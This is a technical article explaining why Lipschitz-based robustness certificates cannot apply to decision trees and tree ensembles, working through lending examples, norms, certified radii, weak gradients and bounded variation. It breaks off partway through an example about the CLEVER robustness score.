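# Decision trees and piecewise-constant classifiers: why Lipschitz robustness certificates fail and what can replace them

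## Trees, perturbations and the robustness radius

A decision tree classifies an input through a sequence of tests, each comparing one feature, such as income or blood pressure, with a fixed threshold. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees combine many trees and are among the most common models for tabular data. Robustness certification is the attempt to prove how far an input can move before a model's prediction changes. For neural networks, one family of proofs relies on a bound on how fast the output can change. A tree's output jumps at its thresholds, so it has no such bound, and proving that its predictions are stable requires a different method.

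### How a tree routes an input

An input is a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one for each of $d$ features. The smallest tree, a decision stump, makes a single test. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$f(x) = w_l + w_r \, \mathbb{1}[x_i \ge b],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The output is $w_l$ when feature $i$ lies below the threshold $b$, and $w_l + w_r$ when it lies at or above it. There are no values in between, however close $x_i$ comes to $b$.

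A deeper tree chains such tests. The input starts at the root, goes left or right at each internal node and stops at a leaf, which holds a class or a number. Suppose a lending tree uses two features, yearly income and the share of income that goes to debt payments. The root sends applicants with income below 30,000 euros to a "refuse" leaf. A second node sends the remaining applicants to another "refuse" leaf if their debt share is at least 0.4, and to the "approve" leaf otherwise. The "approve" leaf therefore contains exactly the inputs with income in $[30{,}000, \infty)$ and debt share in $(-\infty, 0.4)$, a rectangle with two infinite sides.

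The same thing happens in any tree whose nodes test one feature at a time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute the regions from the top down. The root's region is the whole space, and each child inherits its parent's region with one interval cut at the threshold. Each cut splits a box into two boxes, so every leaf's region is a box, a product of $d$ intervals. The leaf boxes cover the space without overlapping, and the tree is piecewise-constant because its output is constant on each box. (A node that tested a weighted sum of features would cut at a slant, and the regions would no longer be boxes.) A point exactly on a threshold can be assigned to either box by convention; Andriushchenko and Hein send it right, and Chen and colleagues send it left.

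CART, the standard algorithm for growing trees, chooses thresholds greedily and without regard to distance. *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) describes how it tries every combination of feature and threshold, scores each split by its Gini impurity (a measure of how mixed the classes are on the two sides), keeps the best split and repeats the search on each side. Gini impurity depends on how many training points of each class fall on each side, so a split scores the same whether those points lie far from the threshold or right next to it. Vos and Verwer report that ordinary trees misclassify many points after tiny changes to the input, which is roughly what one would expect.

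### From many trees to one score

Single trees are often too crude, so practitioners combine them. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe the two most popular ways. In a random forest, each tree trains independently on a random subset of the features, and the trees then vote. In gradient boosting the trees come one after another, and each new tree concentrates on what the earlier ones got wrong. For two classes, with labels $-1$ and $+1$, both fit the same formula:

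$$F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x), \qquad \text{class}(x) = \operatorname{sign} F(x).$$

In a forest each $f_t(x)$ is a vote of $-1$ or $+1$, while in a boosted ensemble it can be any real number. The sum $F(x)$ is the score, and its absolute value $|F(x)|$ is the margin, the amount by which the score must change before the class does. With more than two classes, each class has its own sum, and the ensemble predicts the class $c$ with the largest. The margin is then the gap between the two largest sums, $F_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} F_j(x)$. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines the margin the same way for neural networks.

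A sum of piecewise-constant functions is also piecewise-constant. An input lands in one leaf of every tree, and the score stays the same as long as the input stays in the intersection of those leaf boxes, which is also a box. An ensemble has far more of these boxes than a single tree has leaves. A hundred stumps, with ten distinct thresholds on each of ten features, cut the space into $11^{10}$ cells, roughly 26 billion. This is the main reason the robustness of a single tree is easy to compute exactly and that of an ensemble is not.

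Neither the score nor the margin measures how close an input lies to a cell with a different class. The first test of the lending rule, taken alone, can be written as a stump that outputs $-5$ below 30,000 euros and $+5$ from there up. An applicant who earns 30,001 euros and one who earns 90,000 both score $+5$, and if the lender turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, both get an approval probability of 99.3 percent. Yet the first decision reverses if income falls by just over one euro, while the second reverses only if it falls by more than 60,000. Multiplying both outputs of the stump by a thousand changes no decisions. It raises the first applicant's margin from 5 to 5,000, but she is still about one euro away from a refusal. As von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Robustness*, the score of any classifier that picks a class by the score's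 sign or largest component can be rescaled arbitrarily without changing any predictions.

(The vocabulary doesn't help here. Von Berg and colleagues use "margin" for the distance to the decision boundary, the surface where the class changes. Andriushchenko and Hein distinguish a functional margin, which belongs to the score, from a geometric margin, which is a distance in input space. The word on its own is best kept for the score.)

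Boosting gives little reason to expect a trained ensemble to be more robust than an invented rule. A typical loss is $\exp(-yF(x))$, with $y$ the true label. It shrinks as the score grows on the correct side, but it does not include the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. Andriushchenko and Hein illustrate the result with boosted stumps and boosted trees that classify every training point correctly while the decision boundary runs very close to the points. Their own models, which they trained for robustness, keep the boundary well away and also classify every point correctly, so training accuracy does not distinguish the two kinds of model.

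These results matter because tree models are widely used. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, gradient boosting accounted for 32 percent of all reported AI use cases. Transformer-based models came second with 10 percent, and random forests and decision trees were among the next most common. Medicine and security also produce tabular data, and robustness papers test their methods on breast-cancer and diabetes records and on web spam. Trees no longer consistently outperform other models on such data. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, compared the best model of each family on 1,815 datasets. Boosted trees came first on 31.6 percent of them, neural networks on 33.9 percent and TabPFN, a model pretrained on synthetic tables, on 34.5 percent. Boosted trees did best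 where the features had skewed distributions, and they trained much faster than the neural networks. *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison of 11 models on 142 datasets, found that open pretrained models matched or beat the others on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Trees and conventionally trained networks still led on larger tables and on tasks where the test data come from new groups, such as a hospital absent from the training data. Trees are therefore far from obsolete, and in many of their applications somebody has a reason to make small changes to the inputs.

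### Measuring a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ to the input, usually a small one, that changes the predicted class. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so a measurement error in the worst possible direction counts as much as a deliberate change by a fraudster or spammer.

How small a perturbation is depends on how one measures it. Four measures are common, and the vector $\delta = (0.3, -0.4, 0)$ gets a different size in each:

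| Measure | What it computes | Size of $(0.3, -0.4, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | largest change to any one feature | 0.4 |
| $\ell_2$ | ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16}$ | 0.5 |
| $\ell_1$ | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| $\ell_0$ | number of features that change | 2 |

$\ell_0$ is not a norm, since doubling the vector doesn't double the count, but it suits an opponent who can falsify a few fields of a form by any amount. Under $\ell_\infty$ every feature may move by up to $\varepsilon$ at the same time, so the inputs within reach of $x$ form a box. That is convenient when the leaves are boxes too, and much of the work on trees uses $\ell_\infty$. For a single stump, the distance from $x$ to the threshold is $|x_i - b|$ in $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$, because crossing it requires changing only one feature. The three distances differ when a change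 of class requires crossing thresholds on several features.

All of them except $\ell_0$ also need common units, because a euro and a percentage point of debt are not comparable. The usual remedy is to rescale every feature to $[0, 1]$. Vos and Verwer note that $\varepsilon$ then becomes a fraction of each feature's range, and they set $\varepsilon = 0.05$ on six of their ten datasets. If incomes in the lender's data ranged from 0 to 200,000 euros, this setting would allow a change of 10,000 euros, and the applicant with one euro to spare would have a distance of 0.000005.

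### The radius, and bounds on it

The robustness radius of an input is its distance to the nearest input that gets another class:

$$r^*(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : \text{class}(x+\delta) \neq \text{class}(x)\}.$$

The radius is defined as an infimum (the greatest lower bound) because of the tie rule. An applicant on 30,001 euros who loses exactly one euro lands on the threshold and still gets the loan, but any larger loss means refusal. Her radius is therefore one euro, even though no change of exactly one euro leads to refusal. An applicant on 29,999 euros gets the loan if she gains exactly one euro. In both cases the prediction is stable at every distance strictly below $r^*$.

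The radius measures how stable a prediction is, regardless of whether it is correct. Papers often combine stability and correctness. Andriushchenko and Hein, for example, look for the smallest change after which the model's prediction differs from the true label, so an input the model already misclassifies has radius zero.

A certificate is a proof that the class stays the same within some stated distance of $x$. That distance is the certified radius, and since the proof may be wasteful, it is a lower bound on $r^*$. An attack works from the other side. It searches for a perturbation that changes the class, and when it finds one of size $s$ it has shown that $r^*$ is at most $s$. When it finds nothing, it has shown nothing, because a better search might have succeeded. An exact method computes $r^*$ itself. Hence

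$$\text{certified radius} \;\le\; r^* \;\le\; \text{size of any successful attack}.$$

People easily confuse these, since each method reports a number under the name of robustness. Chen and colleagues ran all three on ordinary gradient-boosted ensembles and averaged the results over 500 inputs per dataset, in $\ell_\infty$ with features scaled to $[0, 1]$. Four of their datasets show how far apart the numbers can be:

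| Dataset | Certified lower bound | Exact radius | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 |
| Diabetes | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| Handwritten digits, 2 against 6 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.152 |
| Web spam | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 |

On the breast-cancer data, the attack's estimate, the certified bound and the exact radius are nearly the same. On web spam, the attack's estimate is about 35 times the exact radius. Anyone who relied on it would believe that the filter tolerates changes of nearly 3 percent of each feature's range, when on average less than a tenth of a percent is enough to change its decision. The certified bound is about two thirds of the exact value, so it underestimates the radius, which is the safe direction. Without the exact value, one could not tell from the attack alone how wrong its estimate is.

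In practice a verifier often checks instead whether any input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ gets another class. Repeating this check in a binary search over $\varepsilon$ approximates the radius, and Chen and colleagues use ten such steps. A method is sound if it certifies only inputs that are robust at $\varepsilon$, and complete if it certifies all of them. Both properties are needed, because a program that never certifies anything is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. An exact method has both. Urban and Miné require soundness of all formal methods but allow a tool to give up completeness, usually for speed. An incomplete tool raises false alarms, meaning that it fails to certify some robust inputs. They also warn that some tools are sound only for idealised real numbers and not for the rounded arithmetic that computers use. For an ensemble this could matter where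 the summed score is very close to zero.

A model's verified accuracy at a given $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that the verifier certifies. Chen and colleagues report a verified accuracy of 78 percent at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ for a boosted ensemble of 200 trees that they trained for robustness on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Their verifier is sound, so the true share of correct and robust predictions is at least 78 percent. It could be higher because the verifier, as they ran it, is not complete. The other 22 percent may include robust predictions that it failed to certify, besides the digits that the model gets wrong and those that a small change would flip.

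Computing the robustness radius exactly, or bounding it well, can take a lot of computing time for large ensembles. Some neural networks can be certified much faster. The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that if a network's score $F$ never changes by more than the distance the input moves, then $|F(x)|$ is at most the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. A single evaluation of the network therefore gives a certified radius. A tree ensemble's score is just as quick to evaluate, so the next question is whether it can also certify robustness.

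## How a Lipschitz bound certifies a prediction

A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance its input moves. The smallest multiple that works is the function's Lipschitz constant $L$. For a score $F$ and any two inputs $x$ and $y$, this means

$$|F(x)-F(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\|.$$

For instance, if $L = 2$, a score of 6 can't fall to zero unless the input moves by at least 3. The certificate applies the same reasoning to other scores and other values of $L$.

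### From the inequality to a radius

Take two classes and an input with $F(x) > 0$. Any input $y$ that gets the other class has $F(y) \le 0$, so the score falls by at least $F(x)$ between $x$ and $y$. Combining this with the Lipschitz inequality gives

$$|F(x)| \;\le\; |F(x)-F(y)| \;\le\; L\,\|x-y\|, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \|x-y\| \;\ge\; \frac{|F(x)|}{L}.$$

The same argument holds with the signs reversed. Every input of the other class is at least $|F(x)|/L$ away from $x$, so $|F(x)|/L$ is a certified radius.

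With several classes the output is a vector of scores, and $L$ now bounds how far the whole vector moves: $\|F(x)-F(y)\|_2 \le L\|x-y\|_2$. The prediction changes from class $c$ to class $j$ only if the gap $F_c - F_j$ closes. This gap is the inner product of the output with the vector $e_c - e_j$, which has $1$ in position $c$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap changes by at most

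$$\|e_c-e_j\|_2\,\|F(x)-F(y)\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|x-y\|_2 ,$$

because $e_c - e_j$ has length $\sqrt{1^2+(-1)^2}=\sqrt2$. The certified radius is therefore the margin divided by $\sqrt2\,L$, the same condition that *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) uses. To see where the factor comes from, suppose the winner leads by 4. The shortest way to close the gap is to lower the winner by 2 and raise the runner-up by 2, which moves the output vector by $\sqrt{4+4} \approx 2.83$, or $4/\sqrt2$. If one measures both inputs and outputs in $\ell_\infty$, the winner can fall and the runner-up can rise by the full $L\|x-y\|_\infty$ at the same time, and the factor becomes 2.

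Using a single Lipschitz constant for the whole score vector can make the certified radius smaller than necessary. Suppose two classes have the scores $3x_1$ and $x_1$, and the input has $x_1 = 1$. The class changes at $x_1 = 0$, so the robustness radius is 1. The score vector has the constant $\sqrt{3^2+1^2} = \sqrt{10}$, so the formula certifies only $2/(\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt{10}) \approx 0.45$. Much of the constant comes from the two scores rising together, which doesn't change the class. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) avoids this loss by bounding each difference $F_c - F_j$ directly. Here the difference is $2x_1$, its constant is 2, and the certified radius is exactly 1.

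### A linear classifier in numbers

Suppose a lender replaces its tree with a linear score on income $x_1$ and debt share $x_2$, both rescaled to $[0,1]$:

$$F(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2 + 0.5 .$$

An applicant at $(0.6,\,0.2)$ scores $1.8 - 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.5$ and gets the loan. The Lipschitz constant is the largest change in the score that a step of size 1 can cause, so it depends on the norm used to measure the step. For this linear score, it equals the dual norm of the weight vector $(3,-4)$. The dual of $\ell_2$ is $\ell_2$, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are each other's duals.

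| Perturbation measured in | $L$ | Certified radius $1.5/L$ | A boundary point at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$ | 0.300 | (0.420, 0.440) |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $3+4 = 7$ | 0.214 | (0.386, 0.414) |
| $\ell_1$ | $\max(3,4) = 4$ | 0.375 | (0.600, 0.575) |

The score is zero at each point in the last column, up to rounding, so the certified radius equals the robustness radius in all three norms. Hein and Andriushchenko prove that their bound is exact for every linear classifier. The reason is that a linear score can fall at its maximum rate all the way to the boundary. Most other scores are steeper in some places than in others, and the certificate then tends to underestimate the radius. (It is also exact when the score is the signed distance to the boundary, as *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) notes.)

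### What the certificate takes for granted

The derivation needs a finite $L$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) calls Lipschitz continuity a mild assumption, and for most neural networks it is. The assumption concerns the score. The predicted label can't be Lipschitz because it jumps at the decision boundary, and every Lipschitz function is continuous. The scores of networks made of linear layers and standard activation functions always satisfy the assumption. Attention layers, the main component of transformers, don't. They weight the input by quantities that depend on the input, and *Lipschitz Thinking* explains that their derivative has no upper bound. Tree scores don't satisfy it either, because they jump.

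Certifying a prediction requires the value of $L$, or at least an upper bound on it. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The product of the layers' constants is easier to compute, and it is an upper bound because a chain of functions can amplify a change by at most the product of its factors. However, this bound can be arbitrarily loose. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, earlier papers used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid activation when the exact value is 1/4. With three sigmoid layers, this error makes the product 64 times larger than necessary and the certified radius 64 times smaller.

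The certificate is sound as long as $L$ is no smaller than the true Lipschitz constant. The power method, a common numerical routine, can violate this condition because it approaches a layer's constant from below, so stopping it early inflates the certified radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* also reports that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the code of GloRo, a well-known certifier. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42 percent of the MNIST test images at $\varepsilon = 1.58$, but attacks within that distance succeeded more often than that figure allows.

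The margin must also be positive, because a tie between two classes gives no certificate. Even a large margin is little evidence of robustness unless $L$ is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* compares two networks on one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. A conventional ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on that image, but the margin falls to zero within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.07. A network with $L = 1$ has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

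### Networks with a built-in bound

Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks usually give every layer a constant of at most 1, so that the product of the constants is also at most 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* distinguishes the methods by where they impose this constraint. Some add a penalty to the training loss that pushes each weight matrix towards orthogonality (an orthogonal matrix preserves lengths), but the matrices end up only approximately orthogonal, so the bound is not strict. Most compute the weights from unconstrained parameters with a formula that guarantees a constant of at most 1. Others start from orthogonal matrices and use an optimiser that keeps them orthogonal at every step. A network that satisfies the bound but learns small margins will have certified radii that are correct but close to zero. Training losses therefore reward a margin above $\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$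 is the radius the designer wants to certify.

As of October 2026, these networks give deterministic certificates with a single evaluation, and their accuracy is still improving. *Lipschitz Thinking* doesn't rank the methods, since the best choice depends on memory, computing budget and target radius, but it reports that adding synthetic images to the training data has raised verified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training set raises verified accuracy by about 5 percent, so each further gain of that size requires another doubling. Nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

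Most of this progress concerns $\ell_2$, whereas much of the work on trees uses $\ell_\infty$. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the usual design, which combines norm-bounded linear layers with element-wise activations, can give only small certified radii under $\ell_\infty$. Suppose each input consists of $d$ zeros and ones, and the label depends on a rule such as whether all features are 1. Some function with $L = 1$ certifies every such input at a radius of 1/2, but for a suitable dataset, no network of the usual design certifies more than $1/(2d)$, which is 0.05 for ten features. Networks that also sort their inputs or take maxima can exceed this limit. A decision tree that tests each feature at 0.5 classifies these inputs correctly with a robustness radius of 0.5 at every one, although its score has no finite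 Lipschitz constant.

### A bound that holds only near the input

A small $L$ proves that a prediction is robust, but a large $L$ does not prove that it is fragile. *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (2021) points out that an otherwise smooth function may be extremely steep on a tiny set of inputs. If those inputs are far from $x$, they make the global constant large without making the prediction at $x$ any less stable.

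Hein and Andriushchenko therefore bound the steepness only inside a ball of radius $R$ around the input. Let $L_R$ be the Lipschitz constant there, for the score $F$ with two classes or for the difference $F_c - F_j$ with more. The certified radius is

$$\min\!\left(R,\ \frac{\text{margin}}{L_R}\right),$$

where with several classes one computes the ratio for each rival $j$, using its own gap and constant, and takes the smallest. The cap at $R$ is necessary because the bound says nothing about inputs outside the ball. Their proof writes the change in the score as the integral of its gradient along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, which stays inside the ball if $\|\delta\| \le R$. Hölder's inequality, the general form of Cauchy–Schwarz, then bounds the integral by $\|\delta\|$ times the largest dual norm of the gradient in the ball.

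Every choice of $R$ gives a valid certificate, so one can search for the $R$ that certifies the largest radius. For example, the score $F(x) = x^2 - 1$ on a single feature has slope $2x$, which grows without limit, so it has no global Lipschitz constant. At the input $x = 3$, the margin is 8 and the slope within $R$ is at most $2(3+R)$, so the certified radius is $\min\bigl(R,\ 4/(3+R)\bigr)$. Choosing $R = 0.5$ certifies only 0.5, because the certified radius cannot exceed $R$, and $R = 3$ certifies only 0.67, because the larger ball contains steeper slopes. The best choice is $R = 1$, which certifies 1. The score reaches zero at $x = 1$, so the actual robustness radius is 2, twice the certified radius.

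In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments with kernel methods and small neural networks, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global bounds then in use. Computing them requires bounding the gradient over a whole ball around each input, and their technique for networks with one hidden layer needs rapidly more computation as layers are added. They remark that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between them, so its global constant would reflect only the transitions. A tree nearly fits this description, but its transitions have no width. Their theorem assumes continuously differentiable scores, which excludes both jumps and kinks.

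### Kinks and the weak gradient

Neural networks often have kinks. The most common activation, ReLU, is $\max(0,x)$, which has no derivative at zero but never changes faster than its input. We therefore need a notion of gradient that allows for kinks and still bounds the Lipschitz constant.

Integration by parts provides one. Let $u$ be a smooth function on an open set $\Omega$, and let $\varphi$ be a test function, a smooth function that is zero outside some closed, bounded region within $\Omega$. Then

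$$\int_\Omega u\,\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial x_i}\,dx \;=\; -\int_\Omega \frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i}\,\varphi\,dx ,$$

with no boundary term, because $\varphi$ vanishes near the boundary. The left side contains no derivative of $u$, so it makes sense even when $u$ has none. A weak gradient of $u$ is a list of functions $g = (g_1,\dots,g_d)$, each integrable on closed, bounded regions within $\Omega$, for which

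$$\int_\Omega u\,\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial x_i}\,dx \;=\; -\int_\Omega g_i\,\varphi\,dx$$

for every feature $i$ and every test function $\varphi$. Two weak gradients of the same function can differ only on a null set, a set of measure zero such as a single point on a line or a line in a plane.

The absolute value $|x|$ has a kink at zero. Splitting the integral there and integrating each half by parts gives

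$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|x|\,\varphi'(x)\,dx \;=\; -\int_0^\infty \varphi\,dx+\int_{-\infty}^0\varphi\,dx \;=\; -\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\operatorname{sign}(x)\,\varphi(x)\,dx .$$

The weak gradient is therefore $\operatorname{sign}(x)$, which is $-1$ to the left of zero and $+1$ to the right. Its value at zero doesn't matter. The gradient never exceeds 1 in absolute value, and $|x|$ is indeed Lipschitz with $L = 1$.

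This agreement is general. On a convex open set, a bounded function is Lipschitz, after changes on a null set, exactly when it has a bounded weak gradient. Its constant is then

$$L \;=\; \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{x}\ \|\nabla u(x)\|_* ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm and the essential supremum is the smallest upper bound that holds outside a null set. Heinonen (2004), in *Lectures on Lipschitz Analysis*, proves the equivalence for ordinary Euclidean distance, and Hölder's inequality extends it to the other norms.

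One direction uses Rademacher's theorem, which states that a Lipschitz function on an open set is differentiable except on a null set. Wherever the gradient exists, its dual norm is at most $L$, because the Lipschitz inequality bounds the slope in every direction. Integrating by parts along lines parallel to the axes shows that this gradient is also the weak gradient. For the converse, Heinonen averages $u$ over ever smaller neighbourhoods. The averaged functions are smooth, and their gradients obey the same bound as the weak gradient of $u$. Integrating along the segment between two points shows that each averaged function satisfies the Lipschitz inequality, and taking the limit gives the same inequality for $u$ outside a null set. Redefining $u$ on that set makes the inequality hold at all points.

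The proof requires a convex domain so that the segment between any two points stays inside it. In a horseshoe-shaped region, a score could rise gently along the curve and still take very different values at the two tips, which lie close together. Rescaling every feature to $[0,1]$ avoids this problem because a box is convex.

The integration-by-parts condition can't be dropped either. A tree's score has an ordinary gradient of zero outside a null set, yet it still jumps, so a bounded gradient there isn't enough.

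## Why a step function has no bounded weak gradient

A tree's score is flat inside each leaf's box and jumps where two boxes with different values meet. Any such jump rules out a finite Lipschitz constant. The quickest way to prove this is to measure the slope across a jump. Integration by parts gives a second proof and shows what the derivative of a tree's score is. A third, topological proof shows that a piecewise-constant score must jump somewhere unless it is constant.

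### The slope across a jump

In the lending example, the stump on income outputs $-5$ below 30,000 euros and $+5$ from there up. Two applicants who earn 29,999.50 and 30,000.50 euros are one euro apart and their scores differ by 10, so $L$ must be at least 10 per euro. If they are one cent apart, $L$ must be at least 1,000. In general, two points at distance $h$ on either side of a jump of size $J$ give

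$$J \le L\,h, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad L \ge \frac{J}{h} \quad\text{for every } h>0,$$

and no finite number satisfies this. The two points differ in one feature only, so $h$ is the same in $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, and changing the norm doesn't help. Neither does redefining the score on a null set, such as the threshold itself, because there are still points on both sides that lie as close together as one likes.

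A weaker condition doesn't help either. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down his inequality in 1864, in a study of Fourier series, and it had an exponent:

$$|F(x)-F(y)| \le M\,\|x-y\|^{\alpha}.$$

A Hölder condition, $|F(x)-F(y)| \le M\|x-y\|^\alpha$ with $0<\alpha<1$, allows functions that are infinitely steep at a point, such as $\sqrt{x}$ at zero, and still gives a certified radius of $(|F(x)|/M)^{1/\alpha}$. But it rules out jumps. Points on either side of a jump of size $J>0$ can be arbitrarily close, so $J \le M h^\alpha$ would have to hold for every distance $h>0$, which is impossible because the right side shrinks to zero with $h$. Any bound on the change in score that vanishes as the distance does rules out jumps for the same reason.

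### Integration by parts

On a line, a step of height $w$ at the point $b$ is the function $u(x) = w\,\mathbb{1}[x \ge b]$. For any test function $\varphi$,

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} u\,\varphi'\,dx \;=\; w\int_b^\infty \varphi'\,dx \;=\; -\,w\,\varphi(b),$$

because $\varphi$ is zero far from the origin. A weak derivative $g$ of the step would therefore have to satisfy $\int g\,\varphi\,dx = w\,\varphi(b)$ for every $\varphi$. The integral would depend on the value of $\varphi$ at a single point, and no ordinary function $g$ can achieve that. To see why, choose test functions $\varphi_n$ with values between 0 and 1 that equal 1 at $b$ and vanish outside the interval from $b-1/n$ to $b+1/n$. Then

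$$|w| \;=\; \left|\int g\,\varphi_n\,dx\right| \;\le\; \int_{b-1/n}^{b+1/n} |g|\,dx .$$

The right side tends to zero as $n$ grows, since $g$ is integrable, while the left side stays at $|w|$. So $w$ must be zero, which means the function has no step. If $g$ were bounded by $L$, the right side would be at most $2L/n$, so $L$ would have to be at least $n|w|/2$, which is again the slope across the jump.

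A step of height $w$ at $b$ has no weak derivative, bounded or unbounded. Its distributional derivative is $w$ times the Dirac measure at $b$, which puts all its mass on one point and so isn't a function. By contrast, $\sqrt{|x|}$ isn't Lipschitz but does have a weak derivative, $\operatorname{sign}(x)/(2\sqrt{|x|})$, which is integrable near zero but unbounded there.

In several dimensions the mass lies on the faces of the boxes. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, writes a two-class tree as a function that equals 1 on a finite union of boxes and 0 elsewhere. For a single box $B$ that runs from $a_i$ to $c_i$ in feature $i$, integrating along that feature gives

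$$\int_B \frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial x_i}\,dx \;=\; \int_{\text{face } x_i=c_i}\varphi\,dS \;-\; \int_{\text{face } x_i=a_i}\varphi\,dS ,$$

where $dS$ is area on the face. The interior of the box contributes nothing. Multiplying by the leaf values and adding up the leaves leaves a measure that assigns to each piece of face its area times the jump across it. If two neighbouring leaves have the same value, their contributions cancel.

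A function has bounded variation if its derivative is a measure of finite total mass, and this mass is its total variation. Every tree's score has bounded variation on a bounded domain. Suppose the lending tree scores $+1$ for approval and $-1$ for refusal, and income is rescaled so that 30,000 euros becomes 0.15. The approval box in the unit square has two edges where the class changes, one of length 0.4 at the income threshold and one of length 0.85 at the debt threshold. The score jumps by 2 across each edge, so the total variation is $2 \times (0.4 + 0.85) = 2.5$. The rest of the income threshold separates two "refuse" leaves and adds nothing.

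Total variation can't replace $L$ in a certificate because it measures how much the score changes over the whole domain, regardless of where or how suddenly it changes. A ramp from $-1$ to $1$ has total variation 2 whether it spans the whole unit interval or a thousandth of it. A step from $-1$ to $1$ also has total variation 2 wherever it occurs, but an input at 0.7 has a robustness radius of 0.2 if the step is at 0.5 and 0.00001 if it is at 0.69999.

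Total variation is useful for other questions about trees. *Infinitesimal gradient boosting* (2021) attaches a measure to each tree and must control the trees' total variation to analyze boosting. *Adaptive Estimation of Multivariate Piecewise Polynomials and Bounded Variation Functions* (2019) proves a near converse, that an array of numbers with small total variation is well approximated by one that is constant on each of a few axis-aligned rectangles. The proof halves the array along one coordinate after another until every piece has variation at most a chosen threshold $\delta$. At most $1 + \mathrm{TV}/\delta$ pieces need splitting in any round, where TV is the total variation of the whole array.

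Kumar uses a stricter measure, Radon total variation, which corresponds to the size of the weights that a ReLU network with one hidden layer of unlimited width needs to represent a function. This measure involves higher derivatives, and the derivative of a Dirac measure has infinite mass, so a tree's Radon total variation is infinite in every dimension. Therefore, no such network with bounded weights can reproduce a tree's score exactly.

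### Finitely many values

The first two proofs assume that the score has a jump, but the jumps in an ensemble can cancel. For example, two stumps with the same threshold and opposite outputs add up to a constant. However, if all the jumps cancel, the score is constant and cannot distinguish between inputs.

If a score $F$ is continuous on a convex domain and takes only finitely many values, it is constant. Suppose instead that $F(x) \neq F(y)$ for some $x$ and $y$. Along the segment between them, $F$ is a continuous function of one variable, so by the intermediate value theorem it takes every number between $F(x)$ and $F(y)$. That is infinitely many values, a contradiction. The result also holds on any connected domain, because the sets on which $F$ takes each value are closed, disjoint and finite in number, and a connected domain can't be split into two or more nonempty sets of this kind.

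The argument doesn't affect a neural network's certificate, which uses the continuous score rather than the label. A tree's score takes finitely many values, just as its label does, so the argument applies to the score as well.

The argument covers any model with finitely many outputs, even if its regions aren't boxes. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier that takes a simple vote. Von Berg and colleagues call the Lipschitz constant ill-defined for discrete outputs. They mention two kinds of neural network that are discontinuous by design: quantized networks, which round their numbers to a few levels, and spiking networks, whose units either fire or don't. For such classifiers, they measure robustness by the average distance to the decision boundary.

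### The zero-gradient fallacy

The ordinary gradient of a tree's score is zero almost everywhere, meaning outside a null set, but it doesn't follow that $L = 0$. If it did, dividing the margin by $L$ would give every input with a nonzero score an infinite certified radius. The applicant on 30,001 euros, who is one euro away from a refusal, would be certified to keep her loan at any income.

The mistake is to use the ordinary gradient in a formula that holds for the weak gradient. The stump's score rises by 10 between 20,000 and 40,000 euros, but its ordinary derivative integrates to zero over that range because the whole rise occurs at a single point, which contributes nothing to the integral.

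Software can make this mistake without anyone noticing. CLEVER, the robustness score that *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced, estimates a local Lipschitz constant by sampling points near the input and recording the size of the gradient at each. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, put a staircase function in front of a network $g$:

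$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\lceil c\,x\rceil}{c}.$$

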